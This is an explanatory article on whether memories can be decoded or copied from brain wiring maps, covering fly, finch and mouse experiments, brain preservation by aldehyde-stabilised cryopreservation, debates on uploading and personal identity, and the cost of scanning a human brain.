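In 2017 researchers examined part of HVC with an electron microscope. Close to the cell body, the fibres of the timing neurons connected almost entirely to inhibitory cells. Farther away they mostly connected to excitatory cells, about half of which were other timing neurons. This fits a chain that extends across HVC, surrounded by local inhibition. But the researchers had only short pieces of most fibres, so they could not put the neurons in order. Doing so would require a map of all of HVC in one bird, which a panellist thought was already possible. The panellist also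 called birdsong one of the easiest memories to try to read, but guessed that there would be no chain.

A larger finch map, by Rother, Januszewski and colleagues, appeared in 2025, but it covers a different area. *A Zebra Finch Basal Ganglia, and an Afternoon* describes the map, which includes about 8,500 neurons and 20 million synapses in Area X of one bird. Area X belongs to a loop that helps young birds vary and correct their song. An adult can sing without it, so it's a poor place to look for the finished sequence, though it may help explain how the bird learned. Kornfeld, who helped make the map, has a research group that studies how the brain stores songs. *Circuits of Birdsong*, the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology's description of that work, says biologists still don't clearly understand how wiring encodes even the simplest learned behaviour.

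### A fly's odour and a mouse's route

Biologists understand much better how a fly's brain encodes odour memories. A decoder could use the Kenyon cells' inputs to work out which cells respond to each odour, then check which group of cells has the weaker synapses. A map of one mushroom body would be enough, and several laboratories already have such maps.

A weak synapse may not look different from a strong one. A participant in the 2025 discussion said it wasn't clear that a memory in the mushroom body has any structural signature. Training could make a Kenyon cell release less transmitter without changing the size of the synapse. In that case, molecular stains might help. E11 Bio, a non-profit whose co-founder was on the panel, has shown that it can detect 24 proteins in a sample while tracing the shapes of its neurons. *Decoding the Inactive Engram* (2026), a review of the steps needed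 to read a fly's odour memory, warns that errors in automated reconstruction could destroy subtle traces.

A mouse's memory of a route would pass the dinner test easily, but researchers understand its code the least of the three. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. If a mouse often runs the same route, the cells along it fire one after another and may strengthen their connections in that order. In *Structure and function of the hippocampal CA3 module*, Sammons, Vezir and colleagues argue that neurons in CA3, a region of the hippocampus, connect to one another much more than researchers had assumed, which would help them replay sequences.

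Even so, a decoder might recover the order of places along a route without identifying where they were. Place cells that lie next to each other don't represent neighbouring places, and a cell's preferred spot can change when the mouse enters another room. Uytiepo and colleagues also found that cells active during learning had no special preference for connecting with each other, which is discouraging for the simplest version of the theory.

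Someone at the 2025 discussion proposed supplying one of the missing names. Researchers would record ten place cells in a living mouse, map the connections between them, and tell the decoders the preferred spot of only one. The decoders would have to predict the other nine. Success would be impressive, but it might not meet the terms of the prize because the test relies on recordings. The fibres between place cells also cross to the other side of the brain, so the map might have to include the whole hippocampus. A 2023 panel on Brain Inspired discussed a funded project that would make a start by mapping ten cubic millimetres of the region.

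Panellists also suggested easier tasks. A mouse could learn to turn left or right in a T-shaped maze, which is a memory of one bit. Alternatively, 10 to 20 mice could each learn to visit the same five obstacles in a different order. There are 120 possible orders, so each memory would hold about 6.9 bits.

Birdsong therefore looks like the best candidate for the prize. The fly is better for a first attempt at copying, because researchers can choose what it learns and already have working simulations of its brain.

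### A copying experiment, step by step

The closest experiment so far to the design below used rats. Xiong and colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory taught rats to go one way for high-pitched sounds and the other way for low-pitched ones (Carboncopies Foundation, 2025). Learning strengthened synapses between the auditory cortex and the striatum, a region that helps select actions. Which synapses grew stronger depended on the rule the rat had learned. But the researchers measured those strengths electrically, in living tissue. A copying experiment would have to recover them from dead tissue and use them in a model.

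1. Choose two odours, A and B, that untrained flies like equally. Toss a coin for each fly to decide which odour comes with the shock. Every fly smells both odours and gets the same shocks, so only the pairing differs.
2. Train each fly in several spaced sessions, so that the memory lasts more than a day. Test which odour the fly avoids, and drop any fly that didn't learn before anyone looks at its brain.
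3. Preserve the brains while the memory is still strong. Give each one a code number, and leave the list of assignments with someone outside the team.
4. Scan the brains in random order with the same equipment. Otherwise the modellers might end up detecting which brains went through the microscope on a Tuesday.
5. Build a model from each map using a fixed procedure. The modellers can develop the procedure on other flies whose training they know, but must stop changing it before they open the test maps.
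6. Simulate both odours in every model and write down which one it avoids. Only then compare the predictions with the list.

The procedure in step 5 must estimate each synapse's strength from the images. It can't use one value per synapse for all connections between two types of neuron, as the current fly models do. The modellers also can't train a test model on the odour task, because that would teach it an answer.

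Correct predictions would still leave open where the information came from, so the experiment needs controls that go through the same procedure.

| Control | Expected result | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained siblings of the trained flies | No consistent preference for A or B | The modellers have built in a bias |
| Trained flies' maps, with strengths shuffled among the Kenyon cells' output synapses | Innate reflexes still work, but predictions are right half the time | The predictions depended on something other than those synapses |
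| A worm's wiring in place of the fly's | Predictions are right half the time | The assignments leaked, or another part of the system supplied the answer |

Shuffling the connection strengths is the most informative control. If the model still extends its proboscis for sugar but no longer avoids the right odour, its general wiring works and the memory was in the shuffled strengths. The worm control guards against the problem with the digital sphinx, whose walking came from a trained controller. Researchers could also give the model builder each test fly's map under another fly's code number, and the predictions should still match the fly the map came from.

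### How many correct predictions are enough

If the maps contain no usable information, each prediction is a coin toss. The chance of getting at least *k* right out of *n* flies is

*P* = [C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k*+1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flies from *n*. For ten flies there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Only one has all ten right, so the probability is 1/1024, or about 0.1 percent. Ten patterns have exactly nine right, which makes the probability of nine or more 11/1024, or about 1.1 percent.

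These figures depend on the coin tosses in step 1. Many experimenters would prefer to train exactly five flies on each odour. If the modellers knew this, they could always name five of each. There are only 252 ways to do that, so they would get a perfect score by luck once in 252 attempts, about four times as often as with coin tosses.

The figures also hold only for a single attempt. A team that tried 20 unrelated procedures on the same ten maps would have about a 19 percent chance that at least one of them scored nine or more by luck, so the modellers must fix the procedure in advance.

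Ten flies may be too few to detect a method that works but makes mistakes. A method that predicts correctly for 80 percent of flies would get nine or more out of ten right only 38 percent of the time, so the team would probably conclude that a useful method had failed. With 30 flies, the team could require 22 correct predictions, a score that has a 0.8 percent probability of occurring by chance. The same method would reach that score 87 percent of the time. Mapping 30 whole brains would be a huge undertaking at current proofreading costs, but the team could scan just the mushroom body and its connections and use an existing map for the rest of the brain.

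The test can use fewer animals if each one learns more. If each fly were trained on ten odours, with a separate coin toss to decide whether each one came with a shock, a decoder that got all ten right for a single fly would match the 1-in-1,024 result. A test using birdsong could make a chance success even less likely. If a team had to match the brain maps of ten finches to recordings of their ten different songs, there would be 10! possible matchings, so the probability of getting them all right by guessing would be 1 in 3,628,800.

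Rich memories are also harder to decode correctly by accident. A difference between two batches of images could produce a perfect score when there are only two possible answers, but it could not reveal the length and order of four syllables. The chance level has to account for how similar zebra finches' songs are, especially if the birds had the same tutor, since a decoder could get many features right by describing a typical song. The matching test avoids this problem because describing a typical song doesn't help tell ten birds apart.

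### Artificial brains with known contents

If the predictions fail, the team could find out whether the problem lies in the brain or the method by testing the method on an artificial brain whose contents the team chose.

Carboncopies Foundation (2024) introduced a project of this kind, the Brain Emulation Challenge. Programmers generate a simulated piece of brain tissue, decide how it works, and produce the data that a microscope or electrode would collect from it. Other researchers then try to rebuild the working circuit from the data alone. Because the programmers know every connection and its strength, which no one knows for a real brain, they can score the result and locate the errors. In December 2025 the foundation was still preparing to launch the challenge. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) reports that the organisers of the decoding prize also plan to publish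 example studies for several animals, each with an artificial circuit on which anyone can practise.

A very simple artificial mushroom body gives an idea of what researchers could learn this way. Let 100 Kenyon cells respond to odour A and a different 100 to odour B, with one synapse each onto the output neuron. Training shrinks the synapses for the punished odour by a fraction *s*, on top of random differences in size whose logarithms have a spread *σ*. The decoder averages the logarithms of the sizes in each group and names the group with the smaller average. It is right with probability

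*P* = Φ( −ln(1 − *s*) / (*σ*√(2/100)) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. No one has measured *s* in a fly for this purpose. Taking *σ* = 0.7, close to the spread in the mouse synapses of Uytiepo's study, gives these results:

| Shrinkage after training | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 3 percent | 62 percent |
| 10 percent | 86 percent |
| 20 percent | 99 percent |

So the decoder could often succeed even though the change in any one synapse is far too small to recognise. But this assumes that the cells for each odour have been identified correctly. If half the cells in each group are wrong and training didn't affect them, the 10 percent shrinkage gives only 70 percent correct predictions. A more realistic artificial brain could include tracing errors, missing synapses and uneven odour responses, and show which reduces accuracy the most.

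Artificial brains contain only the biology their makers thought to include. If real memories depend partly on chemistry missing from the simulation, a method could pass every artificial test and still fail on a fly. Tests on lab-grown neurons would fall between the two. In a 2026 experiment discussed by the foundation's journal club, Zaccaria and colleagues used light to make neurons in a dish fire together, which strengthened their connections. The tissue is real, so it may contain biology that a simulation leaves out, but the experimenters know which connections they strengthened and could check whether a decoder finds them.

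### From decoding to merging

Decoding is the easiest of five tests that cover storage, copying and merging. Later tests generally require more than earlier ones.

A team passes the decoding test if it can name the odour from the map, by any method. Success would prove that the map contains that memory, and that the memory survives death and preservation. It would not prove the same of other kinds of memory, such as a person's recollection of a conversation. One failure would prove very little, because the team might have used poor images or looked in the wrong place. Repeated failure would be much more serious if the same methods worked on artificial brains and the team had also stained the tissue for the likely molecules. It would suggest that the information was somewhere the scans didn't reach, or that preservation had destroyed it.

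The simulated copy must avoid the odour the fly had learned to avoid, without anyone interpreting the map for it. Success would show that connectome copying works for one simple memory. It would also count as decoding, since anyone could find out what the fly had learned by offering the copy both odours. If the memory could be decoded from the map but the copy failed, the map would contain the memory, and the failure would be due to the modellers' equations or missing measurements.

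The copy should also be able to keep learning. Researchers could repeatedly present the feared odour without a shock, and compare how quickly the copy stops avoiding it with how quickly the fly's living siblings do after identical training. They could also teach the copy a new odour and check that it still remembers the old one. Success would show that the model has roughly the right plasticity rules as well as the right synaptic strengths. A copy that failed would be a frozen model, but it would still have passed the previous test.

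Writing the memory into another nervous system would remove the doubt, present in any simulation, that the modellers' own assumptions produced the behaviour. Software would identify the Kenyon cells in a living, untrained fly that correspond to those whose synapses weakened in the donor, by measuring which cells respond to each odour. It would then direct light at those cells to weaken their synapses. The experimenters must not know which odour the software has chosen, or they could be teaching the fly themselves. If the recipients avoided the odour the donor had learned to avoid, the changes recorded in the map would be enough to produce the memory in a real brain. Failure would be hard to interpret, because current tools can't set large numbers of chosen synapses to exact strengths. It also wouldn't invalidate a successful result in software.

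The merging test would combine copies of two flies that had each learned to fear a different odour. The merged model should avoid both odours but remain indifferent to a third, to rule out a model that avoids everything. Success would mean that researchers can separate what an animal learned from the peculiarities of its brain and combine it with what another animal learned. Failure would not count against either copy, because the units in the two copies may not match.

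## What an uploaded person would keep and lose

Suppose the fly experiments succeeded, and researchers used the same methods on the brain of a piano teacher who had died. The resulting model's knowledge would depend on how much of the teacher they copied and whether the model could keep learning.

A generic model would have only the wiring that human brains share. It would start with roughly what a newborn has, such as a sucking reflex and a tendency to look at faces, but no language, music or memory of the teacher's life. If it could learn, it might become a pianist after years of lessons, but it would be a different person from the teacher.

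A frozen copy would have the teacher's synaptic strengths, but they would never change. If the scan captured those strengths accurately, the copy would speak the teacher's languages, recognise old pupils and play the pieces the teacher knew by heart. It could follow a conversation for a short time, because ongoing brain activity can hold information for seconds. But it would form no lasting memory of the conversation, and it would greet a new pupil as a stranger every few minutes. Severe amnesia is similar, but people with amnesia can usually still improve at a skill through practice, and the copy could not.

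A learning copy would start with the same connection strengths and change as the teacher would have changed. It would get to know the new pupil, tire of some pieces and forget others. Relatives who hoped to have the teacher back would presumably want this copy. A model with a perfect connectome could still be unable to learn. Zanichelli and colleagues rate how long a model can keep learning, from seconds to years, separately from the accuracy of its wiring.

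### The rules a map leaves out

To keep learning, a model needs a rule for how its synaptic strengths change:

*W*(*t*+1) = *W*(*t*) + *R*(*W*(*t*), *a*(*t*), *c*(*t*))

Here *W* is the full set of synaptic strengths, *a* is neural activity, *c* is the brain's chemical state, including dopamine and hormones, and *R* is the plasticity rule. A static map gives *W* at one moment but doesn't identify *R*, because different rules can produce the same strengths.

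Two brains could have identical maps but follow different learning rules. One might strengthen a synapse by 1 percent whenever its two neurons fire together, and the other only if dopamine arrives at the same time. If the synapse starts at a strength of 1 in both brains, 100 joint firings without dopamine would raise it to 2.7 in the first and leave it at 1 in the second.

A real brain changes on many timescales at once. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, put the range at less than a millisecond to years. They see no fundamental reason why a sufficiently detailed model of one person's brain couldn't behave indistinguishably from the original, but it would have to cover all of these:

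| Timescale | What happens | What a copy would lack without it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Neurons add up their inputs and fire | Any thought or behaviour |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Recently used synapses briefly become stronger or weaker | Some of its sensitivity to what has just happened |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken for longer | New memories and skills |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | Lasting reorganisation of what it knows |

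Biologists know most about the fastest processes. Their equations for how voltage spreads through a neuron have matched experiments for decades, although nobody knows how closely a human emulation would need to model a neuron's branches. The slower processes depend on more molecular machinery, including chains of enzymes, changes in gene activity and newly made proteins. Existing plasticity rules mostly summarise what happened when researchers stimulated neurons in a particular pattern in the laboratory, and they may not hold in a brain during everyday life.

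It is also hard to watch a rule at work. Electron microscopy shows a piece of tissue at only one moment. Light microscopes can follow some synapses in a living mouse for weeks, but they can't follow every synapse along with the activity and chemistry that changed it.

Recordings from the teacher's lifetime could help narrow down the rules. A "digital twin" is a model that researchers keep updating with measurements from a living original, so a preserved brain can't supply the updates. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a framework in which a twin's accuracy depends on how detailed, complete and updatable the measurements are.

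### How much a wrong rule would matter

The effect of an error in a plasticity rule can grow as the copy learns, while an error in a frozen copy's synaptic strengths stays the same size. Suppose a synapse in the original brain gains 1 percent of its current strength 1,000 times and loses 1 percent 1,000 times. It ends up with about 90 percent of its original strength. If each gain in the copy is 1.1 percent, the same history leaves the synapse at about 243 percent. Real neurons have mechanisms that pull their overall input back towards a normal level, so the drift would probably be smaller, but the modellers would have to get those mechanisms right as well.

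Evidence from medicine suggests that small changes in brain chemistry can affect who someone is and what they remember. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, alter how people process emotions. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, make it harder to form new memories. Lack of sleep disrupts the process that stabilizes new memories, which depends partly on making proteins. Some studies have linked a difference of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, to differences in thinking, though any effect is probably small. By contrast, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak.

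A copy with accurate wiring and slightly wrong rules would therefore probably be coherent. It might resemble the teacher after years on a strong medication, recognisable but perhaps more irritable or slower to learn. It might also grow less like the teacher as it accumulated new experiences. A larger error might push the copy into a state that no living brain could reach, with unpredictable results.

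These examples are good evidence that chemistry affects personality and memory, but they don't show how accurate a plasticity rule has to be. A benzodiazepine strengthens inhibitory signals as soon as it reaches the brain, so some of its effects come from altered signalling rather than altered plasticity, and a frozen copy could have that kind of error too. Most people who take antidepressants also remain recognisably themselves.

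### Learning the rules once

The problem would be much easier if everyone's synapses followed nearly the same rules. They probably do, because the rules depend on proteins, and the genes for those proteins differ little from person to person. Most of what distinguishes the teacher from a neighbour would then be in the wiring and the synaptic strengths. Researchers could work out the rules from other brains, or from neurons grown in dishes, and use them in every later emulation. Where a gene such as COMT does vary, they could read the teacher's version from the DNA in the preserved tissue and adjust the rule to match.

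Hayworth (2018), in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, expects modellers to recognise each neuron's type from its shape, then fill in its ion channels from "side" experiments on other brains. He thinks small errors would tend to cancel out, because many models of the cortex settle into the same stable pattern of activity even when individual neurons are slightly inaccurate.

But a person's rules may depend on more than their genes. Stress and hormones also affect learning, so the teacher's history could have changed how easily particular synapses strengthen. In that case, the team would have to find evidence of those changes in the molecules of the teacher's own brain.

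Hayworth also expects specialists to correct some errors after the copy wakes up. In a short story set in 2098, they adjust an upload until roses look the right colour and vanilla ice cream no longer tastes sour, using the upload's memories as the standard. This could work for perception, because the copy can compare a taste with a memory in seconds. It would be much less useful for plasticity, since nobody remembers how fast their synapses used to change, and an error might take months to show. If the memories were wrong, the specialists would tune the copy to match them.

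### Keeping a brain until someone can scan it

Someone dying now could be uploaded only if their brain were preserved until it could be scanned, and that may be decades away. The best-tested preservation method is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation (ASC), which Aurelia Song and Gregory Fahy published in 2015.

The operators first wash out the blood through the brain's vessels. They then pump in glutaraldehyde, a fixative that links proteins into a firm mesh within minutes, and a detergent that opens the barrier between the blood and the brain. Glutaraldehyde is deadly, so the procedure would kill a living patient. Over several hours, the operators add ethylene glycol, an antifreeze, until it makes up about 65 percent of the solution. They can then cool the brain to −130°C without forming ice, and it becomes a glassy solid in which decay practically stops. Without the fixative, antifreeze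 draws so much water out of the brain that it is hard to tell whether its connections are still traceable.

McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, review what the method keeps. Several of them work for organisations that preserve brains or promote the practice. Membranes and synapses keep their structure, and most large molecules stay in the tissue. But the links between proteins can change the proteins' shapes, and the pumping disturbs the distribution of ions and other small molecules. All electrical activity stops, which would probably erase the teacher's last few seconds of thought. Storing a fixed brain in liquid is simpler than freezing it, but *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* notes that in studies of this kind of storage, antibodies gradually lost their ability to recognise some molecules, which could make those molecules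 harder to stain later.

Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC) is useful for uploading only if the brain's static structure holds the person's memories. Patients cooled for surgery keep their long-term memories through a pause in brain activity, but their brains start working again on their own. Because a brain preserved with ASC never will, someone would have to reconstruct the memories from its structure. Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 were divided on whether enough information would remain to do this.

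The structure itself can survive preservation well in animals. In 2018, ASC won a prize from Hayworth's Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a whole pig brain. Hayworth and Sebastian Seung, the other judge, couldn't image all of it, so they examined samples from randomly chosen regions and traced neurons through them.

Results in people have been much worse. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* describes the best human brain Song has preserved, from a 46-year-old man who had died of the nerve disease ALS. The procedure began about 90 minutes after his death. The fixative failed to reach some regions, and Hayworth judged the connections untraceable even in images from a region it did reach. Later experiments on rats suggested that preservation has to start within about 12 minutes of the heart stopping.

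The law doesn't allow anyone to start preserving a brain before death, so Song's company, Nectome, plans to work with terminally ill people who choose a medically assisted death. It has tested the procedure on pigs after death, with surgery that took as little as four and a half minutes. Future Timeline (2026) reports that images of the tissue showed clear synapses and traceable fibres, but that the researchers recovered no brain activity or memory. In 2026 Song was still seeking the foundation's certification for use in humans. If the teacher had died suddenly at home, the brain would probably have become untraceable before anyone could preserve it.

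### Hayworth and his critics

Hayworth wants hospitals to offer ASC to dying patients who ask for it. When colleagues object that science knows too little about the brain, he answers, "We understand enough to know what needs to be preserved." His main evidence is that four memory systems appear to store memories in the same way. The hippocampus records events, the striatum learns sequences of actions, the amygdala learns emotional associations and the cortex builds up general knowledge. In the standard account of each, learning strengthens or weakens excitatory synapses on spines, which ASC preserves. Hayworth accepts that some memories may depend on a cell's ion channels instead, but fixation holds those in place too, so a future scan could in principle measure them.

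He has been much less friendly to the companies that already sell preservation. When ASC won an earlier prize for small mammals, people asked whether cryonics companies should start offering ASC immediately. He answered with "a steadfast NO" in *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics*.

Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist who studies *C. elegans*, called revival "an abjectly false hope" in 2015. He argued that if a map of connections were enough to simulate a nervous system, someone would already have done it for the worm. Hayworth replied in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article* that biologists still lack general knowledge about the worm's cells but can get it from experiments. He asked what evidence Hendricks had that a detailed map of one worm couldn't show whether that worm had learned to avoid a smell.

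Hendricks replied with an example from taste learning, in which a form of the insulin receptor moves to certain synapses. He knew of no evidence that the synapses change shape, though he thought no one had checked with an electron microscope. If their shape stays the same, an ordinary connectome would miss the memory. ASC might still preserve it, because a receptor is a protein and fixation should hold it in place. One commenter on their exchange pointed out that the two men also meant different things by "connectome". Hendricks meant a diagram of which neurons connect, while Hayworth meant everything an expert could infer from detailed images of the tissue.

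Seung could judge that the pig brain's connections were traceable without believing that connections are enough to bring a person back. In his book *Connectome*, published years before the prize, he called cryonics "closer to religion than to science". According to Scientific American's *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release*, he also worried that neurons might communicate outside synapses. If a model had to include every atom to capture this, it would need an unattainable amount of computing power.

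Some supporters of cryonics object to ASC for a different reason. An article in the magazine Cryonics (2013) pointed out that medicine can't undo the links a fixative makes between proteins. This is a problem for reviving the original tissue, but not for scanning it. The article also argued that neither side could settle the dispute without a test of whether memory survives preservation. Decoding a memory from a fixed brain would provide that test.

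### Whether the copy would be the same person

If the copying worked, a learning copy would say that it was the teacher and that it was conscious, because that is what the teacher would have said. These claims would be evidence of accurate copying, but they couldn't settle whether the copy was the teacher or whether it was conscious.

*Replication Ethics* (2017) separates the question of whether a brain emulation would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person as the original. An emulation is certain to be conscious only on a functionalist view, which holds that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Even a conscious emulation might not be the same person as the original in the sense that someone is the same person they were a second ago.

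Hayworth compares copying a person to moving a robot's software into a new body. He imagines a person and an exact copy waking in identical rooms, one of which is chosen at random to be blown up, and sees no important difference between losing the person and losing the copy. Hendricks replied that each would still rather not be in the room that is blown up. Both views could be right, since the two who wake might be equally good continuations of the original and still be separate people from then on. By 2018, Hayworth was calling the question a matter of personal opinion, because there is no agreed definition of the self.

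McKenzie and colleagues say that most philosophers and members of the public think a person survives if their psychological properties, such as memories and personality, continue. They also allow that survival may come in degrees. If it does, it is unclear how much of the teacher would survive in a frozen copy, which would have the teacher's memories but could never form new ones.

Brain researchers disagree too. In *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026), the McGovern Institute at MIT put that question to six of its researchers, too few to represent the field. Ila Fiete thought transferring consciousness could be possible. Catherine Liang thought whole brain emulation might become a reality if consciousness depends mainly on how the brain is organised, but feared a process that only made a copy while the original person died. Alan Jasanoff found it hard to imagine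 how anyone could upload consciousness, because even a complete account of the brain's neurons wouldn't easily explain why experiences feel the way they do.

Davy Deng and Jeffrey Brown, who work on mapping and modelling brains, focused on the missing science. Deng wants to combine the worm's wiring with the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Brown said researchers don't agree on what would count as "good enough", and worried that people might give up their health or agency for a model that wasn't really them. Caitlin Lienkaemper accepted that a very detailed simulation could be conscious, but doubted that anyone could measure whether it was. In Lienkaemper's view, someone who existed only as thoughts on a computer wouldn't be alive in a meaningful sense: "I am my body as much as I ..."

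## What scanning and running a human brain would cost

Researchers have imaged about one cubic millimetre of human brain in enough detail to see its synapses. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Every estimate of the cost of a full scan is therefore extrapolated from tiny samples, or from plans to scan a whole mouse brain, which no one has done either.

### Preserving and cutting the brain

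Preservation has no known price, because no one has yet preserved a whole human brain well enough to trace its connections. A team that had such a brain would cut it into slabs about a millimetre thick, which laboratories handle routinely. A human brain is about 167 millimetres long, so it would yield about 170 slabs. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and damage at a cut can make it impossible to match the fibres on either side. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that clean cutting gets harder as brains get bigger.

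For most kinds of electron microscopy, a machine then cuts each slab into much thinner sections. If each section is 30 nanometres thick, one slab gives about 33,000 sections and the whole brain about 5.6 million. Most of these are far too wide for a microscope to image in one piece.

Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel, avoids such thin sections. One protocol takes four to five days from fixing the tissue to imaging it. If tissue grows 16-fold in each direction, its volume grows 4,096-fold, so a mouse brain would swell from half a cubic centimetre to about two litres, and a human brain to almost five cubic metres. No one has tried this on tissue close to the size of a human brain. The gel may stretch tissue unevenly, and results vary from batch to batch, so the pieces might not fit back together accurately.

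### Imaging

Microscopes record tissue as voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Tracing neurons takes voxels about 10 to 20 nanometres across. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and average 100 to 200 million voxels a second, after allowing for downtime and changes of sample. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels of 10 nanometres, and a human brain is 2,400 times as large. At the higher speed:

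Mouse: 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels ÷ 200 million per second ≈ 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 80 microscope-years

H: 80 × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

Engineers have measured the scanning speed, but both totals are projections, and real projects may be slower. The Allen Institute has a five-year project to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with two of these microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of them, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. At the same rate, a human brain would take at least 480,000 microscope-years. They also cite a 2023 report for the British medical charity the Wellcome Trust, which put the requirement at about 30,000 microscopes running for a decade.

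Each microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. If every machine lasted five years, 190,000 microscope-years would require 38,000 machines, which would cost $38 billion to $760 billion to buy and maintain. Paying for microscope time at the current rate of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour would cost much more, at least $1.7 trillion for the imaging alone.

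The best demonstration of expansion microscopy for this purpose is a 2025 method called LICONN. It took 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain with an ordinary light microscope, at a resolution fine enough to trace neurons. At that speed, imaging a human brain would take one microscope about 890,000 years. A faster light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times LICONN's rate, but so far at a resolution much too coarse for tracing every neuron.

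| Method | Mouse brain | Human brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 80 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years | Measured speed, extrapolated to whole brains |
| LICONN | 370 | 890,000 | Measured on a thousandth of a cubic millimetre |
| LICONN's tissue preparation with ExA-SPIM's speed | 7 | 16,000 | Hypothetical, as no one has combined them |

An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000, so 16,000 of them would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion and could finish the scan in a year. At that price expansion microscopy looks far cheaper, but the saving depends on a machine that doesn't exist yet.

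Expansion microscopy can also show many more of the tissue's molecules. LICONN's developers stained proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and one that marks the direct electrical connections that electron microscopy tends to miss. A different group has imaged more than 20 proteins by repeatedly staining one piece of mouse brain. Each round adds imaging time. If a microscope recorded four proteins per pass, 20 proteins would take five passes and raise 16,000 microscope-years to 80,000. Software may save some of this work, since LICONN's developers trained a program to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the tissue's shape alone.

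X-ray imaging is faster still. A group of laboratories in Asia and the Pacific plans to use it to image a whole human brain and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, the scan would take a little over two years. But the planned resolution is 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show individual synapses.

### Tracing the neurons

Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Wellcome report estimated a cost of $200 million to $300 million to image a mouse brain, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to proofread the software's tracing. The whole project would take up to 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same report for a much lower proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion", so even the mouse estimate is uncertain.

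The higher range is $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. People working on the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex need about 40 hours to correct one large cortical neuron, which costs $400 at $10 an hour. Most mouse neurons are easier to correct, because about 52 million of the 70 million are in the cerebellum, and the great majority of those are small cells with few branches.

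Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes many ways of joining fragments and uses a second network to check whether each result is shaped like a real neuron. In tests on high-quality images, it sped up proofreading 84-fold. Dividing the Wellcome range by 84 gives $83 million to $250 million for a mouse brain. A second calculation gives a similar figure. Proofreading with PATHFINDER covers about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of human work, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or $74 million at $10 an hour. Both estimates assume that PATHFINDER would work as well across a whole brain, including damaged areas, as it did on a good sample.

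E11 Bio makes neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers use viruses to give the cells different combinations of 18 proteins, which work as barcodes when stained. In a piece of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour. It also let software match two parts of a neuron across a gap of hundreds of micrometres, so a lost section would do much less harm.

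Schons thinks these advances and expansion microscopy could make it possible to finish a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the essay he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Either figure is a small fraction of what the Wellcome report expected.

Barcodes would be hard to use on a person. The viruses have to reach the neurons while the brain is alive, so someone who wanted to be copied would need the treatment before death. One of the best viruses that can be given through a vein reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. The code would also have to be longer, because with 25 proteins that are each present or absent, some 10 million neurons in a human brain would still share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

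PATHFINDER alone wouldn't be enough either. At its present speed, proofreading a human brain would take about 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion at $10 an hour. At the 3.5 hours per neuron that experts spent on the human sample, it would take 300 billion hours. Even so, a human connectome is realistic only if software does nearly all of the checking.

### Storing the images

Imaging the cubic millimetre of human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Imaging a whole brain at 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel would produce about 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 million petabytes. One estimate puts all the world's digital storage in 2025 at 16 zettabytes.

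One program has compressed electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would reduce the images of a whole brain to about 19 exabytes. At a typical cloud price of $20 a terabyte per month, storing that much would cost $4.5 billion a year. The finished map would take up only about a petabyte, so the team could save money by deleting the images after tracing. But if a detail missing from the map turned out to matter, the team couldn't recover it, because the brain itself would be gone.

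Moving the data should be easier. Imaging a human brain in one year would produce about 600 terabits of data a second, or 5 terabits a second after compression. Detectors at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, can produce about 8,000 terabits a second before filtering.

### Working out what the neurons do

Researchers can record the activity of many neurons in a small animal and adjust a model until it behaves the same way, but this won't work for a whole human brain. Probes inserted during surgery have recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once. The record in mice is about a million, roughly 1 percent of the brain, at only two images a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that no one will ever be able to record every neuron in a human brain individually.

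A modeller would instead have to infer each neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules. Researchers could learn how to do this in animals small enough to record and map completely. In the most advanced such project, a team recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons expected the finished map in 2026 and thinks later maps will be much cheaper.

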